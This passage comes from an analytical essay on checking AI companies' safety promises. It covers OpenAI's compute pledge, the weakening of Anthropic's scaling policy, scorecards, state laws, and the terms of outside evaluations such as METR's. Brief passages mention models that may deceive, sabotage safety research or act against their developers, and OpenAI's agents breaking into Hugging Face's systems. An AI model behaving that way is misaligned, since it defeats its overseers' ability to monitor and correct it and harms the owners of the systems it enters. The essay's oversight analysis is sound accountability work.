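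The words "secured to date" also made the pledge smaller than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and therefore pledged 20. If its total later grew to 1,000 units, those 20 would be 2% of the total. But many people understood the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

OpenAI also later gave a broader description of who would receive the pledged compute. In a July 2024 *Letter to OpenAI* from the office of Senator Brian Schatz, senators asked how the company would honor the pledge, or what share safety research was actually receiving. OpenAI replied that it would keep its promise, which it said had always covered safety work throughout the company. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* quoted a post in which Sam Altman applied the 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company". The 2023 announcement partly supports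 this, because it said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But it also said that the compute was for the problem of controlling superintelligence, and that the new team's work would add to existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. If safety work on ChatGPT counts toward the 20%, OpenAI may not have needed to do anything new to keep the pledge.

The evidence that OpenAI fell short is good but not conclusive. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and people who had lost an internal fight over resources might exaggerate how badly they were treated. But they had reason to stay anonymous, because OpenAI's exit agreements still threatened the equity of staff who criticized it. The company could have answered them by publishing one percentage, which would have told its competitors little. It probably broke its promise to the team. On the loosest reading, nobody can tell whether it broke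 its promise to safety research in general until the four years end in July 2027, and then only if OpenAI publishes the figures.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Two months after OpenAI's pledge, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had more of what makes a promise checkable. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models' abilities outgrew its safeguards.

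The policy also committed Anthropic to testing a model for dangerous abilities every three months and each time its *effective compute* (roughly, training compute adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. The tests would be set to give an early warning, with a margin meant to cover sixfold growth in effective compute. If a model reached the warning level before the next safeguards were ready, the company would stop training and investigate. It could resume once it had written better tests if the alarm was false, or once the safeguards were in place if it was real. If the model had already passed the danger level, Anthropic would lock down access to it and senior executives would consider deleting it. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

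The promise was weakest on who would judge whether Anthropic had kept it and what the company would lose if it hadn't. Anthropic ran and interpreted its own tests. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company would lose only its reputation. The policy also made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI.

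Anthropic loosened the policy in stages. In October 2024, it listed four ways it had fallen short of the first version, including finishing a round of tests three days late. It then extended the testing interval to six months. The same rewrite widened the exception, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that Coefficient Giving has funded. A footnote now allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it changed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous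 models without adequate safeguards.

The rewrite of February 24, 2026 removed that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the stricter safeguards are in the second group. The July update, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and only while it believes it has a significant lead. It still promises to keep its existing ASL-3 protections. It also added regular reports on overall risk from its models and a public list of safety goals that it calls nonbinding.

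Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, so tests could neither show nor rule out that a model was dangerous. Second, governments had acted slowly. Third, some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to build, since RAND, a research organization, had described the strictest security level as "currently not possible". A collective action problem lay behind all three: if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

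According to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers called this a broken commitment, and some concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still thought Anthropic had let people believe the pause was more binding than it was.

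### Telling an honest revision from a broken promise

Organizations should sometimes change their promises. An evaluator that promised in 2023 to use a particular test would mislead people if it still relied on that test once every model could pass it. A revision is more likely to be honest if the organization follows the procedure it announced, acts before the promise becomes a burden, and bases the change on facts it could not have known when it made the promise. Anthropic's rewrite does well on the first condition and less well on the other two.

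Anthropic followed its procedure. Its 2023 policy allowed changes with the board's approval, so anyone who read it closely knew that it could change. The company published the new version and explained it at length.

The timing is harder to judge. Anthropic said it was changing the policy before reaching the higher levels, and no outsider has shown that a pause was due. But one related duty was close to taking effect. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, Anthropic had to develop a case explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped both the threshold and the duty. In the company's favor, it had already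 published a report on the risk of sabotage by the same model, which covered much of the same ground.

Only some of the reasons were new. Anthropic probably couldn't have known in 2023 how ambiguous its tests would become. But it certainly knew that competitors might not pause, because its first policy considered a version of that argument and rejected it. The policy stated that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Anthropic may have had good grounds for changing its mind, but it can't claim that it didn't foresee the problem with competitors.

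Williams and Freund also report the justification that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a pause. Any promise has this flaw if its maker is also its judge. Anthropic could have fixed it by keeping the promise to pause and letting an outside evaluator decide when a model had passed a threshold.

The rewrite is best described as Anthropic weakening a promise before anyone could show that it had to be kept. That is less serious than breaking the promise, but it still hurt people who had relied on it, such as someone who joined the company in 2024 because of the promised pause, or a legislator who thought it made a law less urgent. Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite, and his household has a large stake in the company. His reasons may still be right, but they would be more convincing if Anthropic had given up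 something of similar value in exchange. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing or spending for its new safety goals, which would have cost money and been easy to check.

### Grading many companies at once

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines promises that 16 companies made to the Biden administration. Fifteen signed in 2023 and Apple signed in July 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They searched the companies' own publications through the end of 2024 for evidence on each indicator. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed 76% of the time. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

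The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They averaged about 17% there, and 11 of them scored zero. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. They did best, at 92%, on labeling AI-generated sound and images, partly because companies that made neither got the points automatically.

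A zero in this study means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company might guard its weights well but say little about it to avoid helping thieves. Scores can also be too high, because the researchers excluded news reports and leaks. Kahn's article about the Superalignment team, for example, could not have lowered OpenAI's score. The scores measure how well companies document their conduct, which is useful to know, but companies can improve their documentation more easily than their conduct. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report explaining what they did and whether they would have done it without the commitment.

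The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which governments secured at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were partly easier to check. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more later. They promised to publish frontier safety policies by the next summit, in February 2025, and anyone can check whether a document exists. Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with such policies in early 2026, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had none. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Outsiders can hardly check this promise, because each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has met them. Anthropic made the same promise, which is hard to reconcile with a policy that lets the company go ahead because its competitors have.

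Independent graders have since compared the policies. In December 2025, SaferAI, whose main funder is Jaan Tallinn, assessed 12 of them against 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and Anthropic's was the highest. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. One of the most common gaps was that companies did not specify which abilities would make them pause development. That month, the Future of Life Institute, whose largest gift came from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, published an edition of its AI Safety Index that gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and five other companies a D or D−.

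Both gradings predate Anthropic's rewrite, so neither describes its current policy. They are also less independent than they look. Tallinn, who owns Anthropic shares, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and both organizations think AI is very dangerous, which gives them a reason to grade the whole industry harshly. Their agreement that Anthropic leads is therefore only slightly stronger evidence than either grade alone. Readers will learn more from the scores on individual criteria, which they can compare with the companies' documents, than from a total or a letter grade.

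### Keeping a track record

Scorecards show how things stood on one date, so they can miss a promise that a company made and later withdrew. A *track record* lists every promise an organization made, including those it changed, and what it then did. Outsiders can start one by copying each promise word for word, with its date, and saving the page in case the organization edits it. They then write down what would count as breaking the promise before learning what happened, because it is tempting to adjust the standard afterward. When the promise falls due, or the organization changes it, they record the result and the evidence.

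Each promise gets one of four labels. *Kept* and *broken* need evidence of what the organization did. *Changed* means that it altered or withdrew the promise before breaking it, and the entry should specify whether the change made the promise stronger or weaker. *Untestable* means that outsiders can't tell. These are some sample entries:

| Promise | What happened | Label |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: 20% of secured compute for controlling superintelligence | Insiders said its main team got far less; OpenAI published no figures | Probably broken for the team; untestable for the company |
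| Anthropic, 2023: test models every three months | It finished one round three days late and admitted it | Broken, trivially; later changed to six months (weaker) |
| Anthropic, 2023: pause if safeguards fall behind | It withdrew the promise in February 2026 | Changed (weaker) |
| Anthropic, 2023: publish changes to the policy before they take effect | It has published each version with its date | Kept, as far as outsiders can see |
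| Anthropic, February 2026: launch ambitious research projects on security | It reported launching them by April | Kept, by its own account |
| White House signatories, 2023 and 2024: "advancing privacy" | Nobody defined what would count | Untestable |

The labels matter because the same record can produce very different success rates. Suppose a lab made 20 promises. It kept nine, weakened four and broke one, and the other six were untestable. The lab could claim a rate of 90% by counting only the testable promises it didn't weaken. A critic could put the rate at 45% by counting all 20. If the weakened promises count as failures and the untestable ones are left out, the rate is 64%. A fair record gives all four counts so that readers can decide which promises to include.

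Interpreting the counts also requires judging how much a company gave up to keep a promise, or how much harm it did by breaking one. Launching a research project that the company wanted anyway is weak evidence about its motives, and finishing a test three days late does little harm. If a lab gave up a major product launch to keep a promise, that would be stronger evidence than a dozen kept promises to publish documents. Most of the promises Anthropic has kept so far required little sacrifice, so a high percentage shouldn't be given too much weight.

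What a record includes also depends on who keeps it. Anthropic's log of its own changes, the source for the late test in the table, is unusually detailed, but the company chooses what to include. The OpenAI Files, compiled by two watchdog groups and covered in Fortune's *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership* (2025), is also selective. It collects concerns about OpenAI, so it probably does not list the promises the company kept. Using both kinds of source makes it harder for either side to leave things out.

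### When a published policy becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The law applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Their frameworks must explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. If they materially change a framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

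The law thus provides a public record, a procedure for changes and someone to enforce the promise. It also lists topics the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous. But the company still chooses the thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. Suppose one lab promises to stop training at a certain test score, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures". Only the first lab has made a promise it could clearly break, so legal enforcement gives a cautious lawyer a reason to prefer the second wording.

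A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the legal document. Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The law therefore probably requires Anthropic to comply with only the first document, though lying about either could still be illegal. Outsiders should compare the two and assume the company can drop any promise that appears only in the voluntary one without facing legal consequences.

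New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' article *New York RAISE Act*. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers. The fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a major product, but an official finding that a lab broke its own safety policy could drive away customers and staff. Illinois will make developers hire an independent auditor from 2028, but neither New York nor California does, so a violation there may come to light only if an employee reports it or something goes wrong.

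These laws also let a sincere lab easily strengthen a voluntary promise by copying it into the framework the laws require. Breaking the promise would then be illegal unless the lab first amended the framework, and it would have to publish and explain the change. Outsiders can reasonably ask why a lab declines to do this for a promise it advertises widely.

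## Letting outside evaluators look and publish

Outsiders can check some promises from public documents, but only the company has the test results, unreleased models and internal surveys needed to check the rest. A company that wants people to believe its claims about risk can let an evaluator examine this material and publish the findings. How much the report should reassure anyone depends heavily on the terms the company and the evaluator agreed on beforehand.

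### The terms of an outside check

An agreement with an outside evaluator should specify who chooses the evaluator, who pays it, what it may see, who may redact its report, whether it may disclose the redactions, and who can end the arrangement.

A lab that chooses and pays its evaluator can replace one that it finds too strict, and the evaluator knows this. METR accepts access and free tokens from labs but no payment, though each lab still decides whether to work with METR. Apollo Research favors fees, which would let the field grow beyond what donors will fund but would make it more important for someone other than the lab to choose the evaluator.

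Access should include the right to ask for material the lab did not offer. An evaluator that sees only what the lab has prepared can find errors in the lab's reasoning, but it will rarely find what the lab left out.

A *redaction right* is a company's contractual power to remove information from an evaluator's published report. Some redaction is reasonable, since a report could otherwise help someone steal a model or build a weapon. But a company might also remove embarrassing findings without readers knowing. Suppose that 20 of every 100 reports contain a damaging finding, and that companies remove it from 15 of them. Readers then see 95 reports that look clean, including the 15 that were redacted. Seeing a clean report therefore lowers the chance that the evaluator found something damaging only from 20% to about 16%.

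Now suppose the evaluator is allowed to disclose any important redaction, and companies also make important redactions for innocent reasons in eight of the other 80 reports. Readers see 23 reports with a redaction notice, and 15 of those, or 65%, hide something damaging. The 72 clean reports without a notice hide nothing. Without revealing any secrets, the notices make the clean reports believable and give companies a reason to redact less.

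### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In its published risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of these reports. For its October 2025 review, METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could judge whether the redactions hid anything important. Anthropic's report and METR's review both went through several revisions before publication. Anthropic may therefore have fixed some problems before outsiders could see them.

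In May 2026, METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report. The section argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It agreed with the conclusion, but on the basis of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic planned to change the section, so METR wrote an updated review that covered the changes. METR published both reviews, explained how they differed and recommended the original, which judged the report as Anthropic had first submitted it. Publishing only the update would have made Anthropic's work look more careful than it was.

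METR had a good deal of private material to draw on. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what came from an earlier review: five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of a report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to indicate where its conclusions relied on evidence that readers could not see.

The May verdict is fairly good evidence that METR will criticize Anthropic in public, since an evaluator that only wanted to please the company would probably not have published it. It is weaker evidence that METR would publish a finding that could stop a launch. Opus 4.6 was already on the market and METR agreed that the risk was very low, so the criticism did Anthropic little harm beyond some embarrassment.

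METR has also worked on much weaker terms. On September 1, METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR then approved the final text for Anthropic's system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks. METR relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days of access to run a few tests itself. It disclosed Anthropic's editing role at the top of the summary. But someone who hears only that METR evaluated both models can't tell that Anthropic could edit only one of the texts.

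#### Two versions of one claim

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could compare this with a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said it was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

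The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, and the company had some reason to think the true figure was lower still. But a reader would probably take "not yet" to mean that Anthropic was confident, when it privately thought it might be wrong. The difference affected METR's conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

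Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the difference in wording. An agreement should therefore let the evaluator read the private version of any public claim about risk and tell the public if the two differ in emphasis. This would do almost no harm to an honest lab, because the evaluator can describe the difference without publishing the secret figures.

METR's review appeared on November 5, about three months after Anthropic's claim. Brinsa argues that such delays matter more as AI speeds up research, because a model can be helping to build its successor before outsiders know what it can do. A deadline for the evaluator's report would help, although it would have to allow the lab time to check the report for secrets.

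### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), also published that day, estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. METR did the work from August 12 to October 29 and published it a week later. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, which over eleven weeks is roughly half a year of one person's work. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It used Anthropic's free tokens mostly to analyze data.

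METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was for well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and results that are easy to grade. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, and its team was not unanimous.

METR's access was unusually good, and better than it had expected, but it had limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to use the unreleased models itself. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems.

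METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

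Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. Sam McCandlish, who oversees the company's scaling policy, conceded that they would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, as Brinsa reports. But he defended them because the details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their research. A lab that sincerely worried about a race would want to withhold such details, and so would a lab that only wanted to stay ahead of competitors. If 90% of sincere labs and 95% of insincere ones would have made these redactions, the likelihood ratio is about 0.95, so the redactions are almost no evidence about Anthropic's motives.

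METR said Anthropic's redactions left readers depending on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal." Readers can see some of the statistical evidence, such as METR's estimate that scores on a combined set of benchmarks rose at 1.9 times their earlier rate. But they can't see much of what METR used to interpret that figure, so how far they can rely on its conclusion depends on how much they trust METR. METR's ties to Anthropic's staff would matter less if Anthropic had let METR publish more of the evidence.

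The weakest of the terms is that Anthropic alone decided which facts were too sensitive to publish. A lab and its evaluator could instead agree on a third party, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, to settle disputes about redactions. They could also set a date for releasing the redacted passages. A method that would help competitors in November 2026 may be common knowledge a year later, and a lab that knew its redactions would expire would be less tempted to use them to hide embarrassing facts. In the meantime, a second evaluator could read the unredacted report and say publicly whether it agreed.

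### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to more extensive access, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would get "employee-like access" and publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says the six team members work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment and can use its internal tools. Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto a report, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also reported. Most of METR's eleven weeks came before this announcement, so the November assessment doesn't fully test the new terms.

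A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two study what happens inside AI models. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR had already tried a simpler arrangement at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning, so METR could assess the risk of AI agents acting against the company's wishes.

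| Arrangement | Who looks | What they may see | What the company can do to the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot at four companies, spring 2026 | METR | The most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning | Redact, though METR discloses redactions that matter to its conclusions |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Six METR staff; other evaluators get less access | Internal tools and information, much as an employee would | Require narrow redactions, but not veto the report |
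| OpenAI, November 2026 | Four organizations | Whatever falls within the scope agreed with each one | Redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's terms are better for finding something unexpected, because an evaluator with employee-like access can follow up on a worrying remark in a meeting, while one with a fixed scope may have to ignore it. OpenAI's terms are better for getting a second opinion, but only if the four assessors examine some of the same questions. Otherwise, readers still depend on one organization for each finding.

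Both companies' choices of evaluators also raise questions about conflicts of interest. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, it works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting firm that has partnered with Anthropic since December 2025 to sell services based on Claude. Accenture is so large that it hardly depends on this income, but the team that evaluates Anthropic should have no stake in the partnership. Anthropic is also an investor in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's evaluators. This could make Goodfire harsher on OpenAI, and Goodfire should disclose the investment in any report it publishes.

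#### Leaving without anyone knowing

Outsiders should particularly dislike one term of METR's spring pilot, which let a company take part, see that the findings looked bad, and drop out without the public learning about it. Four companies stayed until the end, but readers can't tell whether any others dropped out.

Suppose half of all labs have a serious safety problem, and half of each group, with and without a problem, joins an evaluation. Of those that join, 40% of the labs with a problem and 5% of the labs without one drop out. If the evaluator announces who joined, an observer's estimate of the chance that a lab has a problem rises from 50% to 89% when it drops out. If labs can leave silently, the observer sees only that a lab is missing from the report. Most missing labs never joined, so the estimate rises to just 57%.

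The option to leave silently can also affect what an evaluator writes about the labs that stay. An evaluator that wants to publish a report on four companies has a reason to keep all four happy until publication, because any of them can leave without hurting its reputation.

METR had a good reason to offer this term in a pilot, since companies might otherwise have refused to try something new. The redactions also turned out to be minor. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. But a regular program doesn't need this term. Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicly named their embedded evaluators, so people would notice if one stopped publishing. An evaluator can make that more likely by announcing the start date, the companies involved and the month it expects to report.

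### Whether METR is too small and too easy to remove

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in a September 2026 essay that also called for slower AI development. He cited the government supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Gyges replied, in the essay questioning METR's independence, that METR had too few staff to check Anthropic and that the company could revoke any authority METR had.

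The complaint about size is partly out of date. METR's *Updates* page reported in August 2026 that METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. If an employee costs $500,000 a year (an invented figure), that would pay for about 47 people for three years. But the money also has to cover METR's other projects, and experienced researchers are hard to find because labs want to hire them too.

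A small evaluation team can accomplish a lot if it chooses what to check. Suppose a lab makes 50 claims about its safety practices, five of which are false. An evaluator that checks ten at random has a 69% chance of finding at least one false claim. The lab doesn't know which ten the evaluator will pick, so it has a reason to be careful about all 50. But if the lab can refuse requests, it can steer the evaluator away from the false claims. Anthropic's right to decline METR's requests is therefore a more serious problem than METR's small size. The evaluator should publish how many requests it made and how many the lab refused.

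Gyges is right that the comparison with banks is misleading. A bank can't expel its government examiners, who can demand documents and order it to change its conduct. METR can do neither, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. Defenders can reply that expelling METR would be embarrassing, because Anthropic has advertised the arrangement and people would ask what METR had found. This makes the announcement a modest example of tying hands.

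That deterrent works best against a sudden expulsion. Anthropic could instead answer requests more slowly, invite METR to fewer meetings or decline to renew the agreement, and outsiders might not notice for months. A fixed term of several years would help, as would requiring the company to give public reasons for ending it early. The evaluator also needs a right to publish a final report on what it has already seen, because otherwise a lab could suppress a bad finding by ending the arrangement.

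Cotra (2026), a member of METR's staff, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that outsiders don't have to rely on the authority of METR or any other evaluator. Outside scientists would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but they could form their own view of what the evidence meant. They could also see which evaluators were competent, so it would be harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one. She thinks METR came close to this level of openness in its investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

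This is a good answer to the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic, because it lets critics test the charge. But it works only if companies allow the publication, and the November assessment, which METR published six weeks after Cotra's essay, shows that Anthropic doesn't always allow it. Outsiders still have to trust METR's judgment about Anthropic's research speed.

Besides access, outside evaluators need the expertise to interpret what they see and tests that others can repeat. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made a similar point, EconoTimes reported. Her company is in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators, so she has an interest in how people define a good one. But she is right about repeatable tests, because a second evaluator can catch a lenient first one only by running the same test.

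### What happened when auditors stopped depending on their clients

Pollution control in India provides good evidence that who chooses and pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports. The state of Gujarat required industrial plants with a high potential to pollute to hire outside auditors, who measured their pollution and reported to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years at a randomly chosen half of 473 plants.

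At those plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers also repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants continued to hire their own auditors.

Auditors under the old system reported many readings just below the legal limit. By their count, 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine airborne matter such as soot), when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful at the plants that had not hired them, so the change came from their incentives rather than from better people taking the job. Plants under the new system cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations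 on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

By these figures, a passing audit under the old system was very weak evidence that a plant met the limit. Of every 100 plants, 41 met the limit for particulates but 93 passed. Even if all 41 of those passed, a pass raised the chance that a plant met the limit from 41% to only 44%. If the new system cut false passes for particulates by the same 80%, about 51 plants would pass, and a pass would raise the chance to about 80%.

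The experiment tested all the changes together, so its results don't separate the effect of random assignment and central payment from that of repeat measurements and the accuracy bonus. A lab or legislator who copied only the payment system might get a smaller improvement. The changes also support each other, because auditors have less reason to fear a repeat measurement if the client can reward them for a false report.

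Auditing an AI lab differs from measuring smoke in ways that could make the problem worse or better. The engineers in Gujarat could repeat a reading with standard equipment and compare the result with a legal limit. AI evaluators have no standard instrument for measuring the risk that a model will act against its developer's wishes, so a lenient judgement is harder to detect. But some of them care more about accuracy than an ordinary auditor does, and journalists read their reports closely.

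METR avoids part of the problem because the labs don't pay it. But they do control its access, and METR's reputation, and perhaps its ability to attract donors and staff, depends on being one of the few organizations they let in. A lab that could withdraw access after a harsh report has some of the same power that Gujarat's plants had over the auditors they paid. An evaluator that takes no money from labs is therefore still less independent than an auditor assigned by a third party.

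### Auditors under the White House Accord and Illinois law

Outside checks of AI companies will soon become more common. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Anthropic says it pledged to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards.

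Illinois has gone further, becoming the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). Developers can decline to be evaluated by METR, but they will have to undergo these audits. If a developer can pick its auditor, pay the fee and hire someone else the next year, though, it will have the same influence over the auditor that Gujarat's plants had under the old system, even if the auditor is described as independent.

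Illinois still has time to adopt something closer to the system that worked. A state agency could keep a list of qualified auditors and randomly assign one to each developer, excluding any with serious ties to that developer. Developers would pay into a central fund, perhaps in proportion to their revenue, and the agency would use the fund to pay auditors a fixed fee. A second auditor would repeat a random sample of the first one's tests. If the law doesn't give the agency these powers, legislators could amend it before the first audits.

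Few people can do this work, which is a problem for any such system. If only five organizations can audit a leading lab and two have ties to it, the agency would have to draw from the other three. A random draw would still help, because pleasing the lab would not make an auditor more likely to get the next contract. It would help less if the auditors also sold the labs other services. American law bars accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, and a similar rule for AI auditors would stop a lab from rewarding a lenient audit with a consulting contract.

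The companies that signed the Accord could also adopt some of these terms voluntarily. A lab could publish a list of three qualified evaluators and let a state official choose one by lot. It could put three years of fees into escrow, so that it could not punish a harsh report by withholding payment, and commit to explaining publicly any decision to dismiss the evaluator. These terms would do little harm to a lab that expects honest reports to be favorable, but they could do serious harm to one that is hiding something.

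## Showing restraint while building stronger AI

A good audit can establish how risky a lab's models are, but it can't explain why a company that fears advanced AI keeps making it stronger and selling it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic, as it prepared to list its shares, warned investors that the technology it sells could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company added that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a model with the wrong goals could undermine that work.

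These warnings are weak evidence that Anthropic is sincere, because shareholders can sue a company over risks it failed to mention. But having given them, Anthropic can't later claim ignorance. If its leaders believe what they told investors, they need a good reason to do capability work at all, and outsiders need a way to tell whether the company holds back when it should.

### Why a worried company would build stronger AI

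Safety-branded labs argue that safety research needs the strongest models. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. A researcher can't learn much about deception from a model too weak to deceive anyone. OpenAI had to build GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it canceled in September 2026, before it could find out that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor.

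The need to study strong models is a better argument for training them than for selling them, since a lab could study a model and never release it. The labs answer that the research needs enormous amounts of computing power, and that investors and customers will pay for it only if they get a competitive product in return.

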